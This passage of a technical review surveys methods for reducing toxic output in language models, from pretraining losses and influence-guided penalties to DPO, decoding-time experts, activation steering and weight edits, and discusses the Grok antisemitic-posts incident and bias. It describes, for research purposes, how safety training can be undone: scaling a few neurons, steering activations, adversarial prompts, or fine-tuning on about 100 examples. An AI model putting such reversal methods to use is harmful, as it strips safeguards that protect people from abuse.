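The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. With masking, the model gave fully correct answers about three-quarters as often as with the ordinary loss. It also nearly always avoided names, for instance by writing "he" or "she", although nothing in the training penalised them. This is probably because the ordinary loss raises the probability of the correct word and lowers the probability of all the others. Every harmless token in the training data therefore makes names slightly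 less likely, and with masking nothing raises their probability again. Slurs should become less likely in the same way.

### Why wrong labels do more harm under a penalty

Both methods left the model's predictions of general text unchanged, but they differed on harmless Reddit posts that the models had not seen before. The table gives the perplexities.

| Training | General text | Harmless Reddit posts |
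|---|---|---|
| No Reddit documents added | not measured | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit sentences only | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| All sentences, ordinary loss | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| All sentences, masking | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| All sentences, unlikelihood | 10.83 | 17.91 |

With the unlikelihood penalty, perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 4.5% higher than with masking. It was still lower than for the model trained without Reddit documents, but the penalty cancelled about half the benefit of training on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes a model away from Reddit's style in general, and that masking is safer for subjects where harmless and toxic text look alike.

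They also note that unlikelihood is more sensitive to false positives, meaning harmless sentences that the classifier flags. A simple case makes the reason clear. Suppose a certain phrase is always followed by the same word, the classifier wrongly flags a fraction $q$ of the sentences that contain it, and the model can't tell from the earlier text which sentences those are. With $\alpha = 1$, the average loss on the word is

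$$-(1-q)\ln p - q \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1 - q$. If the classifier flags 5% of the sentences, the model learns to give a certain word a probability of only 0.95. If it flags 30%, as might happen with sentences about a group that people often insult, the probability falls to 0.7 and the model loses 0.36 nats every time the word occurs. With masking, the second term vanishes and the best value of $p$ is 1 however many sentences the classifier flags. The model has fewer examples to learn from, but none of them teaches it anything false.

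Correct flags can do damage too if they cover whole sentences. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the unlikelihood penalty lowers a flagged token's score with a strength equal to the token's probability. In "The referee is an idiot", the word "is" might have a probability of 0.5 after "The referee", while "idiot" has 0.05. The penalty on "is" would then be ten times as strong as the penalty on "idiot".

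This probably explains much of the poor LAMBADA result in the earlier experiment. Korbak and colleagues set the threshold for unlikelihood at a toxicity score of about 0.0008, which many ordinary sentences exceed, and applied the penalty throughout pretraining. The resulting model was very robust to attack. After ten rounds, the most effective prompt drew replies with an average toxicity of only 0.008, a twentieth of the figure for conditional training. But some of that robustness may be an unwanted result of the model becoming worse at predicting English in general, which could also make it worse at writing insults.

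Under conditional training, a false positive gives a harmless sentence the bad label. The model still learns to predict that sentence, but when prompted with the good label, it will write less about whatever the classifier tends to flag.

### Penalising the tokens that cause toxicity

If penalties do most harm when applied to the wrong words, a developer could try to choose the words better. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) penalized the training tokens they estimated would make a model more toxic, instead of the ones a classifier labels toxic.

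They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a piece of training data counted slightly more. For token $j$ of document $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} \approx -\left(\bar{g}_{\text{tox}} - \bar{g}_{\text{safe}}\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_{ij})$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the token. Training on the token would move the model's weights in the opposite direction. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The term $\bar{g}_{\text{tox}}$ is the average direction of weight change that would make a set of toxic continuations more probable, and $\bar{g}_{\text{safe}}$ is the same for harmless continuations. A high score means training on the token pushes the model towards toxic text in particular. Without subtracting $\bar{g}_{\text{safe}}$, common words and punctuation also got high scores,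 because training on them helps the model predict every kind of text.

Removing the most influential documents hardly worked. In a test with a simpler score for whole documents, deleting up to 10% of the training data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third, but made perplexity 21% worse. Coalson and colleagues therefore kept the documents and penalised single tokens. They took the tokens in the top 1% of scores, gave priority to documents with many of them, added the token on either side of each, and stopped at 2% of all tokens. With $T$ as the set of chosen tokens, the loss is

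$$L = -\sum_{t \notin T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t \in T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The experiments used models with up to a billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B on RealToxicityPrompts, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
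|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Replacing toxic documents with clean ones | 36% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Preference training afterwards | 43% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Penalising influential tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

The method reduced toxicity much more than filtering did, even though the filter used the same classifier that graded the results. A different classifier, trained to detect implied hate, measured a smaller but still substantial reduction, from 56% to 23%, so the method did more than suppress swear words.

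This training raised perplexity (higher is worse) by 4% for a model with 160 million parameters, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues describe these increases as within the normal range for such methods, which seems generous for the larger models. After the training, Pythia-1B predicted ordinary text worse than an unmodified model less than half its size. The researchers had removed toxic examples from the test text, so worse prediction of toxic text can't explain the increases.

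They blame the small amount of training data, which hurts larger models more. The form of the penalty may also contribute. The unlikelihood penalty fades as a token becomes improbable, but this one does not. A model can always lower the loss by making the penalized tokens even less likely, so training keeps reducing the probability of tokens that the model has already stopped writing.

Adding the penalty after ordinary pretraining was much more efficient. When Coalson and colleagues trained finished models on up to 800 million more tokens with the same loss, the toxicity probability fell to between a quarter and an eighth of its original level, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This result counts against the view that training has to discourage toxic text from the start, but doesn't refute it, because the late penalty was a stronger intervention than late labels. It does suggest that the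 choice of objective can matter more than the timing.

It is doubtful that the penalty removes a model's ability to write abuse. Coalson and colleagues found that toxic words had very low probabilities even in the middle layers of their model, whereas a model with preference training suppressed them only in the last three layers. They conclude that their models avoid learning toxic representations. But they also computed the average difference in the model's final-layer activity between toxic and harmless prompts, and subtracted a multiple of it as the model wrote. When they subtracted enough, the toxicity probability rose to 100%. The output may have been little more than strings of slurs, but the model evidently still had the words and something that suppressed them. An automatic search for adversarial prompts succeeded against the penalised model 22% of the time, about half as often as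 against an ordinary one.

The influence scores take a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. A small model can compute them for a larger one, processing a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one high-end chip. A dataset the size of Olmo 3's would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or around 4% of the time spent pretraining that model.

### Combining filters, rewriting and tags

These methods can also work together. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a model with 1.7 billion parameters, SafeLM, from training data that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They treated harmful text in several ways:

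- A language model rewrote it with explanations and warnings, which produced 100 billion tokens of new text in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
- The worst documents, with scores of 4 or 5, became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons.
- Those conversations then became articles that teach the same moral lesson.
- Harmful passages that stayed in the data got a tag marking them as potentially unsafe.

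In conditional training, the developer sets the label when using the model. SafeLM instead learns to predict where the tag would appear, so a high probability for the tag is a warning that the text is becoming harmful. While SafeLM writes, a search program compares possible continuations and favors those in which the tag is unlikely. A model must be trained on some harmful text to predict the tag, which is a reason not to filter all such text out.

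With all the measures combined, the success rate of attacks on safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, and scores on standard tests did not fall, though SafeLM refused somewhat more harmless requests. The benchmarks covered harmful requests in general, not only abuse, and the overall figure doesn't isolate the tags' contribution. But Maini and colleagues also compared adding tags in pretraining with adding them only in fine-tuning. When tags were added only in fine-tuning, further training on harmless data was enough to break the association between tag and harmful text.

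Rewriting also has risks. In one of the researchers' examples, the original is a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people "hanging from trees". The tone is gentler, but the opening leaves out the place and date, and the rewrite mentions trees, which the original caption does not. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of such text may learn good attitudes but less specific history.

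### A control channel that text cannot write to

The rest of a text can outweigh a label placed in it. Castillo and colleagues tried to solve this by giving the control signals a separate input. Their model, Mancelle-3B, released in November 2026, has an encoder that processes the signals and a decoder that processes and generates text. The decoder can use what the encoder has computed at each step, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder. A prompt therefore cannot change how the encoder represents the signals, although it can still influence how the decoder uses them.

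The signals cover far more than good and bad. Castillo and colleagues produced them in four steps:

1. They divided educational web pages into segments and ran each one through Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features, then listed the features that were active. Many such features correspond to a recognisable topic or style.
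2. They discarded features that were too rare, too common or impossible to interpret, which left 16,261 out of 65,536.
3. They grouped features with similar meanings and kept the groups that best covered the data. This left 844 signals, each with a description in words.
4. For each training segment, they gave the encoder some of the signals that were present and some that were absent.

During training, the signals describe the segment that the decoder is about to predict, so they reveal part of the answer. If $C$ is the earlier text, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ the signals, the lowest possible loss per segment falls from $H(Y \mid C)$ to $H(Y \mid C, F)$. The difference is the information about $Y$ that the signals contain and the earlier text does not, and the decoder can get it only by using the signals. To make the signals more useful, Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together,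 so that the earlier text was less helpful for predicting what came next.

In ordinary use nobody knows the next segment in advance, so the decoder also learns to predict the next set of signals, and the program feeds these predictions back to the encoder. A developer steers the model by mixing the predictions with a chosen set of signals, which can come from example texts or a one-sentence description. Because the predictions depend on the text, the prompt can still affect the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, but expect that doing so would require access to the model's weights.

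Castillo and colleagues tested steering with 100 concepts and had a language model judge whether each reply expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The closest comparison to Mancelle-3B is Pythia-2.8B, which is similar in size and amount of pretraining and which they trained on most of the same conversations. Mancelle-3B expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with any of four common steering methods, except when the steering was strong enough to ruin Pythia's writing. A version of Pythia with extra training to follow steering instructions in its prompt did better than Mancelle-3B. Two much more heavily trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, responded about as strongly to a plain request in the prompt and wrote better replies overall.

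The channel's advantage appeared in tests where automatic attackers added text to the user's instruction to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. Against one attacker, Mancelle-3B kept about 90% of its steering effect, while Qwen and SmolLM3 with the concept in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. The version of Pythia with extra training kept 85% against that attacker but much less against stronger ones. A smaller Mancelle also held up much better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, which is good evidence that the design is responsible. The protection covers only the text input. When the researchers interfered directly with Mancelle's internal activity, its steering weakened about as much as steering by other methods.

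Mancelle-3B scored slightly lower than the comparable Pythia model on tests of general ability, with 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU and 14.0% against 15.2% on a programming test. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating 54 billion tokens of data nearly ten times. They repeated the data because labelling enough to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself, far more than running a small toxicity classifier.

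It is not yet clear how well this would work for toxicity. The tests measured whether a chosen concept stayed in the replies, but a developer worried about abuse needs to keep it out of every turn of a conversation. The signals also came from educational web pages, which contain little abuse, so the 844 that survived selection may represent it only coarsely. And as with the good and bad labels, if the decoder has learned to write abuse, a person with the weights could use the same signals to make it do so.

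## Can toxicity be removed after pretraining, or only held back?

Further training and steering can make a pretrained model write far less toxic text, but they mostly hold the toxicity back. The model keeps much of its ability to write abuse, and researchers have brought the abuse back with a single instruction or by changing seven neurons. The model's other abilities can decline only slightly, or its score on hard reasoning tests can fall by half.

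### Eighty good answers

A very small amount of further training can change a model's tone. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 80 questions and answers. Seventy questions covered general subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer wrote the answers, each 40 to 340 words long.

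The trained models received lower toxicity scores from Perspective than the originals, and the improvement was greatest for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. Models trained on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia scored in between, so some of the improvement came from training on well-written text. On most tests of general ability, the largest trained model's accuracy was within 1% of the original's.

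The toxicity test was narrow, though. Its 40 questions were all on sensitive subjects that the training targeted, and all in the same question-and-answer format. A model that has learned to answer such questions well might still continue an abusive forum thread with more abuse. The training also replaced some biases with others. The most common descriptive word after "Muslims are" was "Brotherhood" for the largest original model and "Heterosexual" for the trained model.

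### InstructGPT and its three-part objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to maximise

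$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after the first stage. The $\beta$ term is the usual KL penalty, and the $\gamma$ term is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text.

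The pretraining term protects abilities that the KL penalty misses. The penalty averages over the replies the new model writes to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve predictions of text that rarely appears in those replies. Without the pretraining term, the model got worse at translating French, answering questions about a passage and some other tasks. Adding the term reduced all these declines, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tried a larger $\beta$ instead, but this greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

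The same term probably helps preserve toxicity. If the pretraining text includes abuse, the objective rewards the model for continuing to predict it well. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that future work filter this text.

InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, and the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time. How toxic it was depended on the prompt. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic, so training had made the model's existing ability to write abuse easier to bring out. This makes sense because the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first when they judged training answers, even if the user wanted something harmful.

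InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two collections of paired sentences that test for social bias. An unbiased model would give both sentences in a pair the same probability. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made the two probabilities more unequal. This counts as more bias on this measure, although the stereotyped sentence was not consistently the more probable one.

### What safety training costs

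Some of the largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. Every response in one version gave the same kind of short reasoning and then a refusal, while the other version used long reasoning before each refusal. The study then tested mathematics and science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions, which covered harmful requests in general and not only toxicity.

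| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe on this test but erased all its gains from reasoning training. Part of this loss may be unrelated to safety, because a thousand examples with the same brief reasoning could teach a model to stop reasoning early on any question. Training on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include that control.

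The loss of accuracy also varied between models. Training a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on reasoned refusals reduced its accuracy on the science test by only one point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training reduced LIMO32B's accuracy by eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO32B lost accuracy without becoming safer, the loss can't simply be a result of greater safety. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written the reasoned refusals, so they resembled the DeepSeek model's own writing.

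*SAVeR²* (2026) calls this drop in reasoning performance a "safety tax" and tries to avoid it by choosing training questions of moderate difficulty and using rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the large loss from the short refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier attempts and concludes that they reduce the tax but still leave a slight loss in reasoning performance.

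### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

None of these tests can show whether training has erased toxicity or hidden it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the answer inside GPT-2 medium. For each token, this model carries a list of 1,024 numbers through 24 layers. Each layer contains a block of 4,096 neurons, which adds the following to the list $x$:

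$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is what the neuron adds when it is active. Some values make particular words more likely to come next. Lee and colleagues found the toxic ones in three steps:

1. They trained a probe to separate toxic from non-toxic comments using the model's final internal state. It was right 94% of the time, and it gave them a single direction that represents toxicity.
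2. They searched all 98,304 neurons for values that point in nearly the same direction, and kept 128. The most toxic of these raise the probability of swear words, sexual terms or insults such as "idiots" and "losers".
3. They subtracted some of these directions from the internal state while the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, subtracting one neuron's value cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction cut it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6, so the directions do affect toxicity without ruining the writing.

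They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of replies. Both texts in a pair continued the same Wikipedia sentence. The preferred text $y_+$ was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text $y_-$ was one that the researchers had steered towards toxicity. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

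where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

The toxic neurons were still in the trained model. Every set of weights, including those neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, meaning they pointed in almost exactly the same direction. But the toxic neurons had become less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that it matched their keys less well.

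To undo the DPO training, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no increase in perplexity. This is good evidence that the model could still write toxic text, but weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing these neurons' activation, because multiplying a toxic neuron's key by ten would probably raise toxicity in any model.

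### A dispute about the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested more directly whether DPO works mainly by making toxic neurons less active. They set only those neurons' activity in the original model to its level after DPO, which should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity if the explanation were right. In GPT-2 medium, changing the 256 most toxic neurons produced only 24% of the drop. The figure was 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

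The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Those with values pointing towards toxicity tended to become less active, and those pointing away from it became more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the neurons that reduced toxicity, toxicity fell more than it had with DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

The two studies therefore differ on which neurons account for the drop in toxicity, but both find that DPO barely changes the weights. Yang and colleagues' result implies that developers would find it harder to delete a model's ability to write toxic text, because removing a few obviously toxic neurons would leave most of the mechanism intact.

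Although DPO barely changed the weights, Yang and colleagues' figures imply that it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 7% for GPT-2, 28% for Mistral, 72% for Gemma and 112% for Llama. They seem to have reused the preference pairs from the earlier study, in which GPT-2 wrote the preferred text. Training a much better model to favour GPT-2's prose might explain some of the increase.

### Correcting the probabilities of each token

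A developer can also leave the model alone and change its output probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, used two extra models, a non-toxic "expert" and a toxic "anti-expert". Both were copies of GPT-2 with further training on online comments. At each step, all three models produce a logit (a raw score) for every possible next token, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right) \;\propto\; P \left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

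Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$.

Suppose the text so far is "The referee is an" and there are only three candidates. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Main model | Expert | Anti-expert | Correction factor | New probability |
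|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| amateur | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| Englishman | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

The expert gives "idiot" half the probability that the anti-expert does, so the correction factor is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Multiplying each of the main model's probabilities by its factor gives 0.125, 0.675 and 0.8, and dividing by their sum of 1.6 gives the last column. The probability of "idiot" falls from 0.5 to about 0.08. "Englishman" also overtakes "amateur", although the developer had no reason to want that. This happens because the two small models differ in more than toxicity, and the formula passes all their differences on to the output.

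On 10,000 harmless prompts, DExperts reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to 13%. The output's perplexity under a larger GPT-2 rose from 25.5 to 32.4. PPLM, the best method in Gehman and colleagues' comparison, had almost no effect here. DExperts also worked on a GPT-3 model whose weights Liu and colleagues could not access, because the method needs only output probabilities. It reduced toxicity substantially even when the anti-expert was trained on about 650 toxic comments and the expert on a similarly small set of non-toxic ones. These toxicity scores came from Perspective, but people also rated the output as less toxic than GPT-2's and equally fluent.

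DExperts does much less when the prompt is already abusive. In a 2026 rerun on the 1,199 provocative prompts, it reduced the share with a toxic continuation only from 64% to 56%. One likely reason is that the rerun nearly always chose the most probable token, so a correction usually had no effect unless it changed which token was most probable. If the main model gave "idiot" a probability of 96% and the other two words 2% each, the same correction factors would still leave "idiot" at 66%. The original version is limited in another way, because it discards unlikely tokens before the correction and keeps only the most probable ones that together reach 90%. In this example, only "idiot" would remain.

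### Searching for a safer version of the prompt

That rerun comes from Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their own method, TIDE, changes the prompt's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It makes small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings $X$, has the model write a continuation from each version, and scores the toxicity $\Phi$ of the results. It then estimates which way toxicity increases:

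$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

The program moves the embeddings a short distance in the opposite direction and repeats this until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that each embedding still corresponds to its original word. The next table gives some results for GPT-2 Large on the provocative prompts, with three continuations per prompt.

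| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| RAD, weak setting | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.5 |
| RAD, strong setting | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

RAD adjusts token probabilities with a separately trained reward model. At the same perplexity, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was about a quarter lower than RAD's. TIDE's 0.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE keeps searching until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the test uses the same scorer and threshold to decide which texts are toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias also graded the outputs with Detoxify, and TIDE still did better at comparable perplexity. TIDE took up to nine seconds, compared with about one for RAD. A developer willing to generate that many trial continuations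 could simply discard the toxic ones, but the main comparison does not include that simpler method.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state while it writes:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at one layer for token $t$, $v$ is a direction associated with some trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 by subtracting toxic directions. Li and colleagues found that light steering worked better on models pretrained with some 4chan text.

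Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, asked whether every token needs steering. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that differed most between toxic and harmless prompts, combined them into one direction, and steered each token along it with probability $p$. In Gemma-2 2B, steering 11% of tokens reduced the average toxicity score by 0.122, steering 49% reduced it by 0.237, and steering 87% reduced it by 0.263. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting $p$ to 0.5 achieved over 95% of the effect of steering every token, and reduced toxicity more than a carefully written safety prompt did.

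Perplexity and repetition in Gemma's output rose with the share of tokens steered, so steering half of them preserved more of the writing's quality than steering all of them. But Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, which suggests that the two can partly substitute for each other. They kept the strength fixed, close to the point where more steering stops helping, as they reduced the share. Steering every token more gently might therefore have worked as well as skipping some. All these results relied on several safeguards, such as restoring the internal state's original size after each change. In one test the safeguards reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30, so the loss of quality depends largely on how carefully a developer steers the model.

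Yang and colleagues also tried editing neurons' activity directly. For Llama, this matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241 and raised perplexity by about 2%, whereas DPO more than doubled perplexity. But the edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the originals, so perplexity again did not reflect some of the damage.

### Editing the last layer

EigenShift is similar to steering but changes the weights once, before the model is used. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, in *Redefining Experts*, worked on the final layer, a matrix $W$ that turns the internal state into a score for each token. Any such matrix splits into separate directions with different strengths:

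$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. The researchers measured how active each direction was just before toxic and non-toxic tokens. They then reduced the strengths of the directions most associated with toxic tokens and rebuilt the matrix.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
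|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 11.1% | 4.7% | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Mistral | 9.9% | 4.7% | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% | 2.3% | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Falcon | 9.7% | 3.2% | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% | 8.0% | 22.1 | 22.0 |

The results for MPT and Falcon are very good. For LLaMA-2, perplexity rose by 58%, which Shaik and colleagues describe as minimal, and for GPT-2 XL the method hardly worked. They also show that a cruder edit, setting the activity of supposedly toxic neurons to zero, can be far worse. It eliminated toxicity in LLaMA-2 and raised perplexity to about 43,500, because the model no longer wrote English.

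In one of Shaik and colleagues' examples of success, the original model continued a news-style sentence about a group of men with an allegation that they had raped a 15-year-old girl. After EigenShift, the model wrote "assault" instead. They count this as a neutral replacement that preserves the meaning, but it removes the most important fact in the sentence.

### When a change of instructions goes wrong

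The easiest way to change a finished model's behaviour is to change its instructions. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic comments. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported widespread condemnation and quoted a statement from Grok's account that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

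xAI later blamed old instructions. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the problem to a code update on the night of July 7. The update had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, one of these instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI also said the update had led Grok to draw on users' posts even when they contained extremist views.

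A few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI did not name this change as the cause. Both sets of instructions encouraged the same kind of output, and xAI's statement includes no test that separates their effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

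Both quoted instructions called for bluntness, not antisemitism. But much of the online writing by people who boast of being willing to offend is also bigoted, and a model that has learned from it may produce bluntness and bigotry together. If Grok's input also included extremist posts, they would have made an extremist continuation even more likely. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can similarly produce broader faults, but xAI attributed this case to a few lines of text.

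### Which aims do these methods meet?

These experiments suggest that the methods are best at making toxic text rare in ordinary use and at keeping the model able to recognise it.

| Method | Rarely toxic unprompted | Does not continue toxic text | Cannot write toxic text | Still recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALMS | Yes, on the questions tested | Not tested | Probably not | Probably |
| InstructGPT | Somewhat, if asked to be respectful | Somewhat, if asked to be respectful | No | Probably |
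| DPO | Probably | Partly | No | Probably |
| DExperts | Mostly | Barely | No | Yes |
| TIDE | Probably | Yes, according to classifiers | No | Yes |
| Sparse steering | Probably | Partly | No | Yes |
| EigenShift | Clearly improved in four of five models | Not tested separately | Probably not | Probably |

DExperts, TIDE and sparse steering don't change the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the original model without the extra program. The same programs can also make text more toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE could search for more toxic continuations, and Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that steering could be reversed too. EigenShift does change the weights, but it shrinks the toxic directions without deleting them, and further training could presumably strengthen them again.

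The effects of DPO and similar training are harder to reverse by accident, but people can still reverse them deliberately. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which as few as 100 training examples undid a model's safety training, so anyone who wants to remove the safeguards from a model with public weights can do so.

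## Does making a model less toxic make it less biased?

Making a model less toxic sometimes makes it less biased, but it can also make the model worse for the groups attacked in toxic text. In small models, deleting toxic sentences from the training data weakened stereotypes. Other ways of detoxifying a model made it much worse at predicting African American English and text that mentions minorities. Some models trained on human feedback described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly, but still associated African American English with words like "rude" and "ignorant".

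### Changing a proportion

Suppose that 10% of the biographies of scientists in a training set are about women. Each biography may be accurate and polite, so a filter that scores documents one at a time would not detect the imbalance. A developer could delete biographies of men until the numbers matched, but that would remove 80% of all the biographies, along with the science and history in them.

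Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, proposed changing the model's proportions directly. Some of their constraints are "pointwise", meaning that every text must satisfy them, as with a ban on slurs. Others are "distributional" and apply to the outputs as a whole, such as a rule that half of all biographies should be about women. Many distributions satisfy any given set of constraints, and Khalifa and colleagues look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model $a$. For a single constraint, the solution is

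$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\, e^{\lambda \phi(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ is about a woman and 0 if not, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\lambda$ is the number that gives the right share.

To go from 10% to 50%, the odds have to rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so $e^\lambda$ is 9. After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 5 times as probable as before, and each biography of a man is 0.56 times as probable. If real biographies of scientists are still 10% about women, the new model predicts them slightly worse. The extra log loss per biography is

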